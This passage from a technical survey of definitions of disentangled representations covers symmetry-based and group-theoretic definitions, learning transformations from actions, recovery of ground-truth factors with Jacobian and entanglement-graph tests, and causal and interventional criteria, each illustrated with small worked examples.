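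They also gave CCI-VAE four dimensions, enough to represent two circles. It used only two, as expected, because its training objective penalizes every extra bit in the code and nothing in the images suggests that the opposite edges meet. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (2020) similarly concluded that standard VAEs do not generally learn linear disentangled codes without a change to the training objective.

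### Rotations in three dimensions

Higgins and colleagues point out that, under this definition, no disentangled code can split an object's orientation into turns about the x, y and z axes, because turns about different axes do not commute. This is surprising because the split seems as natural as dividing a position into three coordinates.

The same two rotations can produce different orientations when done in a different order. Suppose x points to your right, y points away from you and z points up, and a toy rocket stands upright in front of you. A quarter turn about x tips the nose towards you. A quarter turn about y then spins the rocket about its own length, so the nose still points towards you. In the other order, the turn about y tips the nose to the right, and the turn about x leaves it pointing right.

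Suppose one part of a code responds only to turns about x and another only to turns about y. Each part would register its own quarter turn whichever came first, so the two orders would give the same code even though they leave the object in different orientations. The rotations that relate such pairs of orientations can be combined to make any rotation in space, so an equivariant code with these separate parts would have to be the same for all orientations. The group of rotations in space, SO(3), is not a direct product of the rotations about three axes, so orientation has to take up a single part of the code. That part can still be separate from colour, because turning an object and repainting it commute.

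One could regard this as a discovery, because the definition explains, before anyone trains a model, why turns cannot be separated into three independent parts. It also explains why the flat figures in the running example cause no such difficulty, since they all turn about one axis.

The symmetry definition also has a drawback, because it can reject codes that are easy to read. Pilots describe an aircraft's orientation by three angles: yaw (its heading), pitch (how far the nose is raised) and roll. A code that copied these angles would be easy to read, and for most orientations it would also be modular and explicit. Eastwood and Williams similarly treated two viewing angles of a teapot as separate factors. If the transformations are rotations of space, the symmetry definition rejects such codes because the angles, though good labels, do not correspond to independent operations. Changing the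 pitch alone requires turning the aircraft about a horizontal axis whose direction depends on the yaw. When the nose points straight up, yaw and roll become turns about the same axis, so many different pairs of yaw and roll angles describe one orientation.

Rotations in three-dimensional space don't commute, and any system that predicts their effects must account for this. Requiring each factor to be an operation that commutes with the others, however, is a choice built into this definition. It seems right for a robot that handles objects but too strict for a person who only wants to read off a heading.

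### Modularity, compactness and explicitness again

Higgins and colleagues hoped to settle the older disputes about what a disentangled code should look like. Their definition requires modularity, defined over subgroups instead of factors. It does not require compactness, since each part of the code may have any number of dimensions. Ridgeway and Mozer's example of representing an angle by its sine and cosine is therefore acceptable. Only the stricter version of the definition requires linearity.

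The definition's position on explicitness is less clear, because its three conditions do not require a code to capture all the factors. Higgins and colleagues write that their definition agrees with the general view that a code should do so, at the level of detail set by the chosen split of the group. But Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that a constant code satisfies all three conditions, including the linear version, for every possible split. If every state has the same code, every transformation can leave that code unchanged, so equivariance holds trivially and no part responds to the wrong subgroup. The obvious repair is to require that the code also be one-to-one, which brings the definition close to Zhang and Sugiyama's combination of modularity and explicitness.

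The verdicts on several codes for column and hue, with more than two of each, are as follows.

| Code | Disentangled | Linear disentangled | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p₁, h) | yes | no | yes |
| (e^{2πip₁/N}, e^{2πih/N}) | yes | yes | yes |
| The same two dials, tilted | yes | yes | yes |
| (e^{2πi(p₁+h)/N}, e^{2πih/N}) | no | no | yes |
| Constant | yes | yes | no |

Another gap concerns properties that no transformation in the group changes. Higgins and colleagues call moves and colour changes symmetries because they do not change the object's identity. If the grid could contain an arrow, a heart or a crescent, shape would therefore have no subgroup and no part of the code to itself. The hue part could then encode shape as well. For example, the hue dial could have a radius of 1 for arrows, 2 for hearts and 3 for crescents. Repainting the object would still turn the dial, and moving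 it would still not affect the dial, so the code would satisfy the definition even though its hue part reveals the shape. Later methods deal with such properties explicitly. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025), for example, describes a method that learns which components of a code a transformation changes and which it leaves invariant.

The argument for the linear version is mostly convenience. If moves act as matrices, an agent can learn to predict their effects from fewer examples. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested a related task, inferring the agent's move from two successive codes. Small classifiers did best with the linear code, but the nonlinear disentangled code did best when training examples were scarce. With enough data and a large enough classifier, every code they tried led to perfect accuracy, including an entangled one. They describe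 the advantage as not very substantial, so this is weak evidence for preferring either version.

### What still images cannot settle

The main objection of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues is that one cannot learn a symmetry-based code from unordered images. Their example is an object that can be red, green or blue. In one world, repeated steps along the colour wheel take it from red to green to blue and back to red. In another, they take it from red to blue to green. The two worlds have the same states and the same group, and they can produce the same set of images. But a rule that a step takes the code for red to the code for green is right only in the first world. With ten colours, there are 362,880 possible orders around the wheel. To choose between them, one needs transitions, which are records of an image, the action that followed and the next image.

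The argument is sound, but it applies more directly to the action on the codes than to the codes themselves. Under the general definition, an encoder that keeps colour in its own part of the code and gives each colour a different value is acceptable in both worlds, and only the rule for the step differs between them. A suitable encoder might therefore be learned from still images, as it nearly was with CCI-VAE, without the images showing what the transformations do.

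In the linear version, the order of the colours can also affect which encoders qualify. Suppose an encoder places red, yellow, green and blue at 1, i, −1 and −i on the unit circle, but the true order is red, green, yellow, blue. The step from each colour to the next would have to take 1 to −1 and −1 to i. No linear map can do both, because if it takes 1 to −1, it must take −1 to 1. The encoder has therefore put the colours in the wrong places, and no one could tell this from the images alone.

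Higgins and colleagues had already suggested that agents might find useful transformations by acting and observing what stays the same. For example, gravity could help an agent tell vertical moves from horizontal ones. They connected this to the proof by Locatello and colleagues that images alone do not determine the factors. The missing information has to come from another source, and actions are one possibility.

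### Learning the transformations by acting

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built a model, Forward-VAE, that learns the code and the action together, with one matrix for each of the four moves. Besides the usual VAE objective, training penalises the squared difference between the code the matrix predicts for the next image and the code the encoder computes from that image. The model learned to represent horizontal and vertical position as two separate angles, and its matrices were very close to exact rotations of about 60 degrees per step. But the researchers had designed each matrix to affect only one pair of coordinates. When they removed this restriction, the code was still linear and equivariant, but horizontal and vertical position were no longer separate, so the separation had come from the design and not from the transitions.

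Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, assumed much less. They required only that every action should rotate the code in some way. Any rotation in n dimensions is a product of rotations in the n(n − 1)/2 planes formed by pairs of coordinates, so with n = 4 each action has six angles to learn. Training works as follows:

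1. The encoder computes the code of an image from a recorded sequence.
2. The model applies the matrices for the next few actions to this code, one after another.
3. A decoder turns each result into an image.
4. The encoder, the decoder and the angles all change so as to reduce the difference from the images the agent actually saw.

To encourage a split, they added a penalty equal to the sum, for each action, of the squares of all the angles except the largest. The penalty is zero for an action that turns the code in a single plane. This is slightly stricter than the definition, because the planes follow the coordinate axes.

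On a 10 × 10 wrap-around grid, the method learned a separate rotation for each axis, without any information about which moves belonged together. Up and down rotated one plane by 36 degrees in opposite directions, and left and right did the same in another plane. Without the penalty, the codes still formed a torus (the surface of a ring, made by joining the opposite edges of a sheet), which is the right overall shape, but each move mixed several dimensions. The models with the penalty also predicted the results of long sequences of moves more accurately. CCI-VAE, which was trained only on still images, again encoded the positions as a flat grid.

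A second test helps explain that flat grid. In the images, an object at one position overlaps with where it would be one step away, so neighbouring positions look alike. Quessard and colleagues removed this clue by replacing each image with a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the position, which made every position equally different from every other. CCI-VAE then found no structure at all, while the model that learned from actions still found the torus. This is good evidence that the VAE had learned the similarity of images, not the effects of moves.

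Another experiment used a teapot that turned by 72 degrees about any of three axes in front of a background with five colours. The model assigned the six turns to three dimensions of its five-dimensional code and the two colour changes to the other two, as the theory of three-dimensional rotations requires. However, three numbers cannot identify every orientation if turns act on them as ordinary rotations. They behave like an arrow fixed to the teapot, and turning the teapot about that arrow leaves the code unchanged. This is another case in which equivariance does not guarantee explicitness. Adding a second arrow in another direction, making six numbers in all, would solve the problem.

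Other methods differ in what they take as given. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* needs sequences of images but no labels for the actions between them. *MIRROR* (2026) uses recorded robot data and assumes the symmetry group is known. It learns how the group acts on observations and on the robot's actions, and penalises violations of the rules that a group action must obey. In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025), the designers specify which coordinates each action must leave unchanged. In the last two methods, people supply much of the structure before training starts.

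### Changes that cannot be undone

A group requires every transformation to have an inverse, but many ordinary changes cannot be undone. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of eating an item. They also note that adding a second object to the grid world would break the symmetry whenever the first object came close to it. They suggest that the symmetry might still hold approximately elsewhere.

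Occlusion, where one thing hides another, causes a different problem. If an object is hidden behind a screen, its image is the same whether it is red or blue, so both states have the same code. When the object moves out from behind the screen, the red and blue states get different codes, so no rule can determine the new code from the shared one alone. Higgins and colleagues reply that an agent can often undo an occlusion by moving to where it can see. This is reasonable in practice, but it changes the set-up, because the code would then have to depend on several observations instead of a single image.

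In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2025) worked out when an agent's actions form a group. They count two sequences of actions as the same transformation if both lead to the same final state from every starting state. The transformations form a group that acts on the world if and only if every action is possible in every state and has an inverse that works from every state.

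Their simplest example is a 2 × 2 wrap-around grid. Left and right have the same effect there, as do up and down, so there are only four transformations: stay, move sideways, move vertically, and do both. They form a group. Now put a wall between the two cells of one row, and let an attempt to walk through it have no effect. From the cell to the left of the wall, a step left goes round the edge to the other cell. From that other cell, a step left hits the wall, so the agent stays there. Both starting points lead to the same place, and no single action can take the agent back to both. The agent can always return to where it was, but the action that achieves this depends on where it started. The four transformations have become 26, and their order now matters. (Dean and colleagues list them as commutative, but starting to the left of the wall, "left, then right" ends where it began and "right,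 then left" does not.)

Without inverses, the transformations form a monoid, which keeps the other requirements of a group. If the agent cannot even attempt a blocked move, some sequences are undefined, and Dean and colleagues describe the result as a small category, a structure in which only some pairs of transformations can follow one another. With the wall, there are then 59 distinct transformations. They answer the objection by arguing that equivariance does not require inverses. The formula m(T · w) = T · m(w) makes sense for any of these structures, and so does the requirement that each component of the structure change only its own part of the code. They use category theory, a general mathematics of composable transformations, to restate both conditions more generally.

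For example, an agent might move around a ring of four cells and be able to eat one item, which it can reach from any cell. The effect of a sequence of actions depends only on the agent's net movement and whether it eats, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 transformations. The code (e^{2πip₁/4}, e), where p₁ is the agent's position and e is 0 before the agent eats and 1 afterwards, is equivariant. Moving changes only the first component, and eating changes only the second, setting e to 1. The extension covers this world, but the original definition does not, because no action resets e to 0.

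In the version that Dean and colleagues analyse, however, eating has an effect only when the agent is in the same cell as the item. Two action sequences are now equivalent if they produce the same net movement and lead to a meal from the same starting cells, so there are 4 × 16 = 64 transformations. The code (e^{2πip₁/4}, e) is still equivariant, but it no longer splits in the required way, because the effect of eating on e depends on the agent's position. Position and the state of the item still look like two separate factors, and a code that copies them is modular and explicit. The extended definition can describe this world, but it does not count that code as disentangled with respect to moving and eating. Dean and colleagues list as open questions the conditions for separating reversible from irreversible actions and how to treat partial views of the world, continuous actions and changes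 that the agent did not cause.

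## Disentanglement as recovery of the true variables

Higgins and colleagues tried to define disentanglement without a list of factors. Most theorists have since gone the other way. They assume that a true list exists and that the data come from it through x = g(y), and they ask whether the code gives the list back. On this definition, a code is disentangled if it equals the ground-truth factors except for their order and a separate invertible change of each one. For factors y₁, …, yₙ and a code z₁, …, zₙ, there must be a permutation π and invertible functions u₁, …, uₙ of a single variable such that

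zⱼ = uⱼ(y_π(j)) for every j

Eastwood and colleagues state the definition in this form. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) had already proved a result to the same standard, and Simon and colleagues still use that standard in 2026. For position p₁ and hue h, the code (eʰ, 2p₁) qualifies even though it swaps the factors and distorts the hue. The code (p₁ + h, p₁ − h) fails because each coordinate mixes the two factors.

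Images alone do not determine the order or scale of the true variables. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, explain that a decoder can undo any invertible change to the code and produce the same images. A theorem about recovery therefore needs assumptions that rule out every change except reordering the coordinates and transforming each one separately. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) calls recovery up to order alone the "gold standard", which is stricter than the usual definition.

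### The Jacobian test

The Jacobian of the composite map m is the matrix of its partial derivatives. It has one row for each code coordinate and one column for each factor, and each entry gives the rate at which that coordinate changes when only that factor changes. With columns for p₁ and h, the two codes have these Jacobians:

```
(eʰ, 2p₁)            (p₁ + h, p₁ − h)

|  0   eʰ |          |  1    1 |
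|  2   0  |          |  1   −1 |
```

The left-hand matrix has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column, so swapping its rows makes it diagonal, but no reordering makes the right-hand matrix diagonal. For continuous factors, recovery corresponds to a Jacobian that is diagonal up to a permutation at every setting of the factors. Checking one setting isn't enough. For example, the Jacobian of the code (p₁, h + p₁²) has rows (1, 0) and (2p₁, 1), so it is diagonal only at p₁ = 0.

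A code can have a diagonal Jacobian at every setting and still mix factors if some combinations of factors never occur. For example, suppose figures in the middle third of the image never have a hue above 0.5, while figures to the left and right can have any hue. The code's first number copies p₁, and its second copies h, except that it adds (h − 0.5)² when the figure is on the right and h is above 0.5. No small movement changes the second number, because a figure with a hue above 0.5 cannot cross the middle. The Jacobian is therefore diagonal everywhere. Yet the second number depends on position, since a hue of 0.9 is encoded as 0.9 on the left and 1.06 on the right.

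Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, call a code like this locally disentangled. They prove that, under some conditions on the two decoders, local disentanglement extends to all settings if the possible settings form one region without holes and fixing any single factor leaves that region in one piece. The example fails the second condition because fixing the hue at 0.9 leaves two pieces. When every combination of factor values is possible, the Jacobian test and the definition agree.

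### Entanglement graphs

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* describes the pattern of zeros as an entanglement graph. Its entanglement map v, the inverse of m, takes the learned code to the true factors. The graph links code coordinate j to factor i unless one can compute factor i without coordinate j. If v is differentiable, a link is missing exactly when the matching entry of v's Jacobian is zero everywhere.

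A model is completely disentangled if every factor and every coordinate has exactly one link. The full definition also requires the learned pattern of influences between variables to match the true one, up to the reordering given by those links. A model is partially disentangled if its graph lacks some links but is not a one-to-one match, which ranges from a code missing a single link to one that is almost fully separated.

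The paper's main example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, whose horizontal positions are the factors. A remote control steers the robot, and the learner sees only the images and the commands. Suppose the learned model fits the data perfectly and uses no more links from commands to code than the true system has. Under the paper's assumptions, one code coordinate is then an invertible function of the robot's position, while the other two may still mix all three positions. Another version relies on how the objects affect one another over time. If the robot follows the ball and bumps into it, the tree gets its own coordinate but the robot and ball stay mixed. These two influence and are influenced by the same things, so the learner cannot tell them apart from the pattern of influences.

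The direction of the entanglement graph matters. In the code (p₁ + p₂, p₂ + h, h + p₁), each number depends on only two of the three factors. But recovering p₁ takes all three numbers, as (z₁ − z₂ + z₃)/2, and so does recovering either of the other factors. The entanglement graph is therefore complete, and the code is not even partially disentangled, whereas a graph drawn from factors to code would lack three of its nine links. The direction doesn't matter for complete disentanglement, because a map that reorders the factors and changes each one separately has an inverse of the same kind. It doesn't matter in the paper's theorems either, because the maps they allow have inverses with the same pattern of possible links.

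*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) draws the graph from factors to code. The factors are the fixed parameters of a physical system, such as masses and spring constants, and the encoder reads a recorded trajectory. Suppose the system has two parameters and each affects a different moving quantity, so there are two links. If the code stores half the sum and half the difference of the parameters, predicting either quantity requires both numbers, so the model needs four links. A model limited to as many links as the true system cannot use this mixed code. The argument works for a given parameter only if no other parameter affects all the same quantities.

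Many systems fail that condition when we count every influence that could ever occur, but meet it when we consider each moment separately. For instance, a ball's mass affects another ball only when they collide. In a simulation of five colliding balls, a model whose graph could change with the system's state consistently separated the parameters, while a model with one fixed graph did not separate them at all. Trajectories also introduce a kind of entanglement that single images don't have, because the code for a ball's mass might vary with where the ball started. Baumgartner and colleagues rule this out by assuming that trajectories connect all parts of the state space.

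### Recovery by blocks

Sometimes it is enough to separate groups of factors. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of two balls moving in a plane, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. A code is disentangled by blocks if each ball has its own pair of numbers, whatever axes that pair uses. The Jacobian then has a 2 × 2 block for each ball and zeros everywhere else, up to the order of the blocks. In the running example, (p₁ + p₂, p₁ − p₂, h) fails the coordinate version of the definition but passes the block version if position counts as one block. The block version seems the better standard for position, since there is no obvious problem with describing a place by diagonal axes.

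*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) requires only one block. Training uses pairs of images, each an original and an altered copy. The factors that the alteration leaves unchanged are the content, and those it may change are the style. The content block must hold "all and only" information about the true content, which means the block is an invertible function of the true content. If the two images differ only in hue, the block must determine position and orientation and ignore hue, but it may mix position with orientation. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) gives conditions under which one can also recover the style as a second block. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) allows several content blocks, each made up of the factors shared by some set of views.

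### What recovery adds to modularity and explicitness

In the phrase "all and only", explicitness is the "all" and modularity is the "only". Recovery implies both, because each coordinate depends on one factor and inverting uⱼ returns that factor. Recovery also requires that the code contain nothing else. The redundant code ((p₁, p₁), h) is modular and explicit, but it contains an extra copy of p₁, so it does not count as recovery. A code with an extra coordinate of noise does not count either.

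The converse holds if the code has as many coordinates as there are one-dimensional factors and every combination of factor values is possible. Modularity then guarantees compactness, as Carbonneau and colleagues noted, and explicitness requires the function that links each factor to its coordinate to be invertible. Eastwood and colleagues prove a similar result for their scores: with equal numbers of coordinates and factors, perfect modularity, compactness and informativeness guarantee recovery, provided that a coordinate gets zero importance only if the predictor never uses it. Importance measures based on average performance can violate this condition, because a coordinate that improves predictions for some images and worsens them for others may have an average effect of zero.

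A code can recover the true factors without making them easy to read. If hue h is uniform between 0 and 1 and the code stores h¹⁰, the mapping is invertible, but a linear regression on that coordinate explains only 44 per cent of the variance in hue. Eastwood and colleagues show that if the simplest predictor, a linear one, must also predict the factors perfectly, then for standardised variables the code can differ from the true factors only in order and signs.

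### Separate by how they act on the data

None of this explains what makes two factors separate. If separate means statistically independent, the answer depends on how the factors are distributed, and collecting more red figures on the left can change it. Matthes and colleagues look instead at how the factors act on the data. Their conditions don't depend on how often each combination of factor values occurs, as long as the same combinations remain possible.

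Their strictest condition, Type D (for "disjoint"), requires that no pixel respond to small changes in both factors. If two balls never overlap, for example, moving one changes only the pixels around it. But if a learned code stores the sum and the difference of the balls' horizontal positions, changing either number moves both balls, so the two numbers affect the same pixels. A model whose parts must affect separate pixels cannot use this code, even if the two positions are Gaussian and independence alone would not rule out the rotation.

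Each factor must also be irreducible, meaning that it does not split into parts that affect separate pixels. If one factor were the joint state of two distant balls, a code could group one of those balls with a ball from another factor and still satisfy the condition. For irreducible factors, Matthes and colleagues prove local recovery by blocks, and their other theorem can extend this result to all settings.

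Type D is a strong condition, which shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion all violate. It also suits separate objects better than the properties of a single object. Moving a figure and repainting it both change the pixels along its outline, so position and hue in the running example would count as one factor under Type D. Matthes and colleagues offer weaker conditions, each with further assumptions. One allows the sets of pixels that two factors affect to overlap, as long as neither set contains the other. Another requires the image to be a sum of separate images, one for each factor, as in the decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues.

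*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the more general principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, a car can move without changing the street, but its front and back halves must move together for it to remain a car. The paper expresses this complexity through higher derivatives of the decoder, which allows some interaction between objects, such as one reflecting in another. Matthes and colleagues accept that mechanistic independence, unlike statistical independence, has no universal definition, so researchers still have to choose a condition.

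### Whether there are true variables to recover

The main objection to this approach is that it presupposes a true set of variables. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* acknowledges this, and calls the idea of a ground-truth decoder "the very basis for a mathematical definition of disentanglement". Suppose one programmer draws figures from their horizontal and vertical positions, and another draws the same figures from their positions along the two diagonals. An encoder that returns the horizontal and vertical positions is completely disentangled relative to the first program and entangled relative to the second, although the images and the encoder's output are the same in both cases.

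One can reply that the definition is a standard for proofs and makes no claim about nature. A recovery theorem is conditional on some description of the data meeting its assumptions. If one does, then every model that meets the theorem's conditions on models and fits the data perfectly has the same code as that description, up to reordering the variables and transforming each one separately. Any two such models must therefore agree with each other in the same sense. This guarantee is useful even to someone who doubts that the world comes with a list of factors, because without it two training runs on the same data could produce incompatible codes.

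This reply seems right about the theorems. It gives less support to the claim that a model trained on ordinary photographs has found "the" factors, because the assumptions determine which description the theorem picks out, and people dispute who should choose them. Suitable assumptions could select either programmer's description of position.

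## Causal and interventional definitions

One way to choose between two descriptions of the same images is to consider the effect of changing one factor. Causal definitions treat two factors as separate if setting either one does not affect whatever determines the other, even if the factors are correlated in the data.

### Interventions and causal graphs

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use the example of weather stations. Altitude A and average temperature T are correlated because altitude affects temperature. A causal graph shows this as an arrow, A → T, from the cause to its direct effect. A structural causal model also gives a rule for each variable:

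Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, and the disturbance Uᵢ covers everything else that affects Xᵢ. The disturbances of different variables are independent. For the stations, the rule might be T := 15 − 6.5A + U, with A in kilometres and T in degrees Celsius.

An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. For example, moving a station from sea level to an altitude of 2 kilometres cools it by 13 degrees, but heating the air around it back to 15 degrees does not change its altitude. Someone who only observes a temperature of 15 degrees, however, should guess that the station is near sea level. If A is altitude and T is temperature, p(A | T = 15) denotes the distribution of altitude after observing a temperature of 15 degrees, and p(A | do(T = 15)) denotes the distribution after setting the temperature to 15 degrees. A hard intervention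 sets a variable to a constant, as in this example, while a soft intervention changes the variable's rule or its disturbance.

A variable's mechanism is the rule that sets its value, or the conditional distribution that follows from that rule. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. For example, the distribution of altitude, P(A), differs between Austria and Switzerland, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both, so P(T|A) is nearly the same. In the reverse factorization, P(T)P(A|T), both terms differ between the countries. Schölkopf and colleagues call the causal factorization, P(A)P(T|A), "disentangled" and the reverse one "entangled".

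Independence of mechanisms is a much weaker condition than independence of variables, which is the special case where the causal graph has no arrows. For instance, a fork and a knife tend to appear together on a table, but one can remove the fork and leave the knife.

### Factors with hidden common causes

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, apply the word "disentangled" to the process that generates the data before they apply it to a code. Their graph has three levels, C → G → X. The factors G = (G₁, …, G_K) cause the image X, and confounders C, which are common causes and may be hidden, can affect several factors at once. The process is disentangled if it has the form

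C := N_c,  Gᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ),  X := g(G, N_x)

where the Ns are independent disturbances and PAᵢ contains only confounders. No factor may therefore cause another. In their example, a robot handles printed objects whose colour and shape are correlated because the 3D printers can make some shapes only in certain colours. The printer is a confounder. Repainting an object does not change its shape, so colour and shape still count as separate ingredients.

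The two pooled collections of figures from the start of the running example have this same structure. The collection a figure comes from affects both its hue and its shape, and 41 per cent of all figures are red arrows. Let a be 1 for arrows and 0 for other shapes, and suppose one code component copies a. The component averages 0.82 among red figures and 0.18 among the rest, even though it does not respond to hue. Repainting every figure red would leave its overall average at 0.5.

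To measure how well a component withstands such changes, Suter and colleagues define an interventional robustness score. Suppose the component is z = a + 0.2r, where r is 1 for red figures and 0 for others. One can find its robustness as a record of shape as follows:

1. Set the shape to an arrow and let hue vary as it does in the data. Half of all figures are red, so z averages 1.1.
2. Now set the hue as well. The component becomes 1.2 for red and 1.0 for other hues, a shift of 0.1 either way. This shift is the post-interventional disagreement.
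3. Take the largest shift that any hue can cause, which is again 0.1.
4. Average this worst case over the shapes, weighted by how common they are. The result is still 0.1, because the shifts are the same for figures that are not arrows.
5. Divide by the largest distance that z can move from its overall mean when every factor may change. The mean is 0.6 and z ranges from 0 to 1.2, so this distance is 0.6.

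The score is 1 − 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The same component scores 0.17 for hue, because changing the shape moves it by 0.5. Suter and colleagues take the higher score as the component's disentanglement and the factor that gives that score as the one the component captures.

If the graph is right, one can estimate the effect of setting one factor without repainting anything, by comparing images within each combination of the other factors and weighting these combinations by their overall frequency. For the component that copies a, red arrows contribute 1 and other red figures 0, each with weight one half, which gives the correct 0.5. The method needs labels for all the factors and examples of every relevant combination. If no printer ever made a red heart, one could not estimate from the data how the encoder responds to one.

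Because the robustness score uses worst cases, it can detect faults that are hidden in averages. In one model, a component that was almost a linear function of an object's size ranked in the top 18 per cent of components on Eastwood and Williams's type of score and in the top 33 per cent on Ridgeway and Mozer's. It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on robustness, because changing the object's position or orientation could still change the component's value considerably.

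The focus on worst cases can also give odd results. Suppose hue and shape are independent, half the figures are arrows, and a component copies the value of a except that it adds 1 for a hue found in one image per thousand. The component contains at most 0.011 bits of information about hue, but its robustness is 0.67 as a record of hue and only 0.33 as a record of shape. The formula therefore assigns it to hue, which is wrong, although the low score for shape is a useful warning.

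Robustness also does not measure explicitness; the shape-only code, for example, is perfectly robust. In *On Causally Disentangled Representations*, Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian (2021) found that models could reach good robustness scores after very little training, while their reconstructions were still bad. Similarly, in Suter and colleagues' comparison of five models, the β-TCVAE had the highest robustness (0.72) and the lowest informativeness (0.74), while the ordinary VAE had the lowest robustness (0.33) and tied for the highest informativeness (0.82).

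Reddy and colleagues keep the three-level graph but add two tests. Unconfoundedness requires different factors to use different code dimensions. It relies on the robustness score to decide which dimensions belong to which factor, so it can inherit mistakes like the one above. For each pair of factors, Reddy and colleagues divide the number of dimensions the two share by the number that either uses, average over pairs, and subtract the result from 1. If hue uses dimensions 1 and 2 and shape uses 2 and 3, the score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. Counterfactual generativeness addresses the problem of bad reconstructions directly by testing the images a decoder produces. Changing the part of the code for the background should change the picture's background, and changing the part for a ball's texture should not. *C-Disentanglement* (2023) objects that such scores are only necessary conditions, and that training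 a model to satisfy them implicitly assumes there are no confounders and returns to a search for statistical independence.

### Fixing one part and resampling the rest

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) split disentanglement into two properties. Instead of intervening, one can test each property by the simpler operation of holding part of the code fixed, redrawing the rest and decoding the result. Let sᵢ(z) be the true value of factor i in the image decoded from z, and let a prime mark a second draw.

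- **Consistency:** with zᵢ fixed, redrawing the rest of the code never changes factor i, so E[(sᵢ(zᵢ, z_rest) − sᵢ(zᵢ, z′_rest))²] = 0.
- **Restrictiveness:** with the rest fixed, redrawing zᵢ changes no factor except i, so E[‖s_rest(zᵢ, z_rest) − s_rest(z′ᵢ, z_rest)‖²] = 0.

The code z = (p₁, h − p₁) separates consistency from restrictiveness. Its decoder draws a figure at position z₁ with hue z₁ + z₂, so (0.5, −0.3) gives a figure at 0.5 with hue 0.2. Redrawing z₂ never moves the figure, so z₁ is consistent with position. But raising z₁ to 0.6 moves the figure and changes its hue to 0.3, so z₁ is not restricted to position. z₂ is restricted to hue, because changing it changes nothing else, but it is not consistent with hue, because hue still varies with z₁ when z₂ is fixed. Varying one number at a time would reveal the problem with z₁ but might miss the one with z₂.

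In general, as the example also illustrates, a part is consistent exactly when the rest of the code is restricted to the remaining factors. So if each individual part is consistent, each is also restrictive, and the whole code is disentangled. Shu and colleagues also require the decoder to produce the same distribution of images as the real process, which rules out codes that discard a factor.

These rules show what a given kind of training data can guarantee. Photographs of different people wearing the same glasses can make one part of a code consistent with glasses, but they cannot guarantee that changing this part leaves the face unchanged. Combining image pairs that differ in size and shape with pairs that differ in shape and colour guarantees restrictiveness for shape, the factor common to both sets. Across 864 models, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated, even though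 neither implies the other. Shu and colleagues suspect that this correlation is why many researchers believed that pairs sharing a factor were enough to disentangle it.

Both tests allow for correlated factors, because the second draw comes from the conditional distribution given whatever stays fixed. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, get a similar result using only conditional independence, with no causal graph. The drawback is that resampling can only produce combinations that occur. If every red figure were an arrow and every other figure a heart, fixing the hue would also fix the shape, and a part that mixed the two would pass the tests. An intervention could make a heart red and reveal the mixture.

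### When one factor causes another

The graph of Suter and colleagues excludes cases where one factor of interest affects another, as a child's age affects height. Suppose that height in centimetres is 80 + 6 × age + U, where U is the child's disturbance. A five-year-old who is 115 cm tall is 5 cm above the average for that age. A code could hold the two variables, (5, 115), or the two disturbances, (5, +5). (Age has no cause in this model, so it is its own disturbance.)

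| Situation | Age and height | Age and disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Now | (5, 115) | (5, +5) |
| One year older | (6, 121) | (6, +5) |
| Same age, 5 cm taller | (5, 120) | (5, +10) |
| Height set to 120 at age 5 | (5, 120) | (5, +10) |
| Height set to 120 at age 6 | (6, 120) | (6, +4) |

Ageing changes both age and height in the code of variables, but only age in the code of disturbances. If someone sets every child's height to 120 cm, the height coordinate is the same for all of them, but the disturbance coordinate now depends on age. Judged by recovery, each code is entangled relative to the other, because the derivative of height with respect to age is 6 when the disturbance is fixed, and the derivative of the disturbance with respect to age is −6 when height is fixed.

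The argument for encoding disturbances is that they are independent, so every combination of their values makes sense. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) argues that if a code recovers the disturbances behind the true causal variables, one can intervene on those disturbances and still generate valid images. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a model whose encoder maps an image to the disturbances. The rules fᵢ then turn these into the causal variables, and a decoder turns the variables into an image. If the rules are unknown, the decoder has to perform both steps, and the model is an ordinary autoencoder.

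The rule that factors must not cause one another is also a reason to treat disturbances as the factors. Under this rule, age and height cannot both be factors because age affects height, but age and the disturbance in height can. Reddy and colleagues adopt the rule deliberately and study only graphs in which confounders cause factors and factors cause images.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, argue for the variables, because these are the concepts people have names for. In their example, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the position and length of a shadow. The encoder first produces independent disturbances ε, and an extra layer converts them into the representation z by solving

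z = Aᵀz + ε,  so z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε

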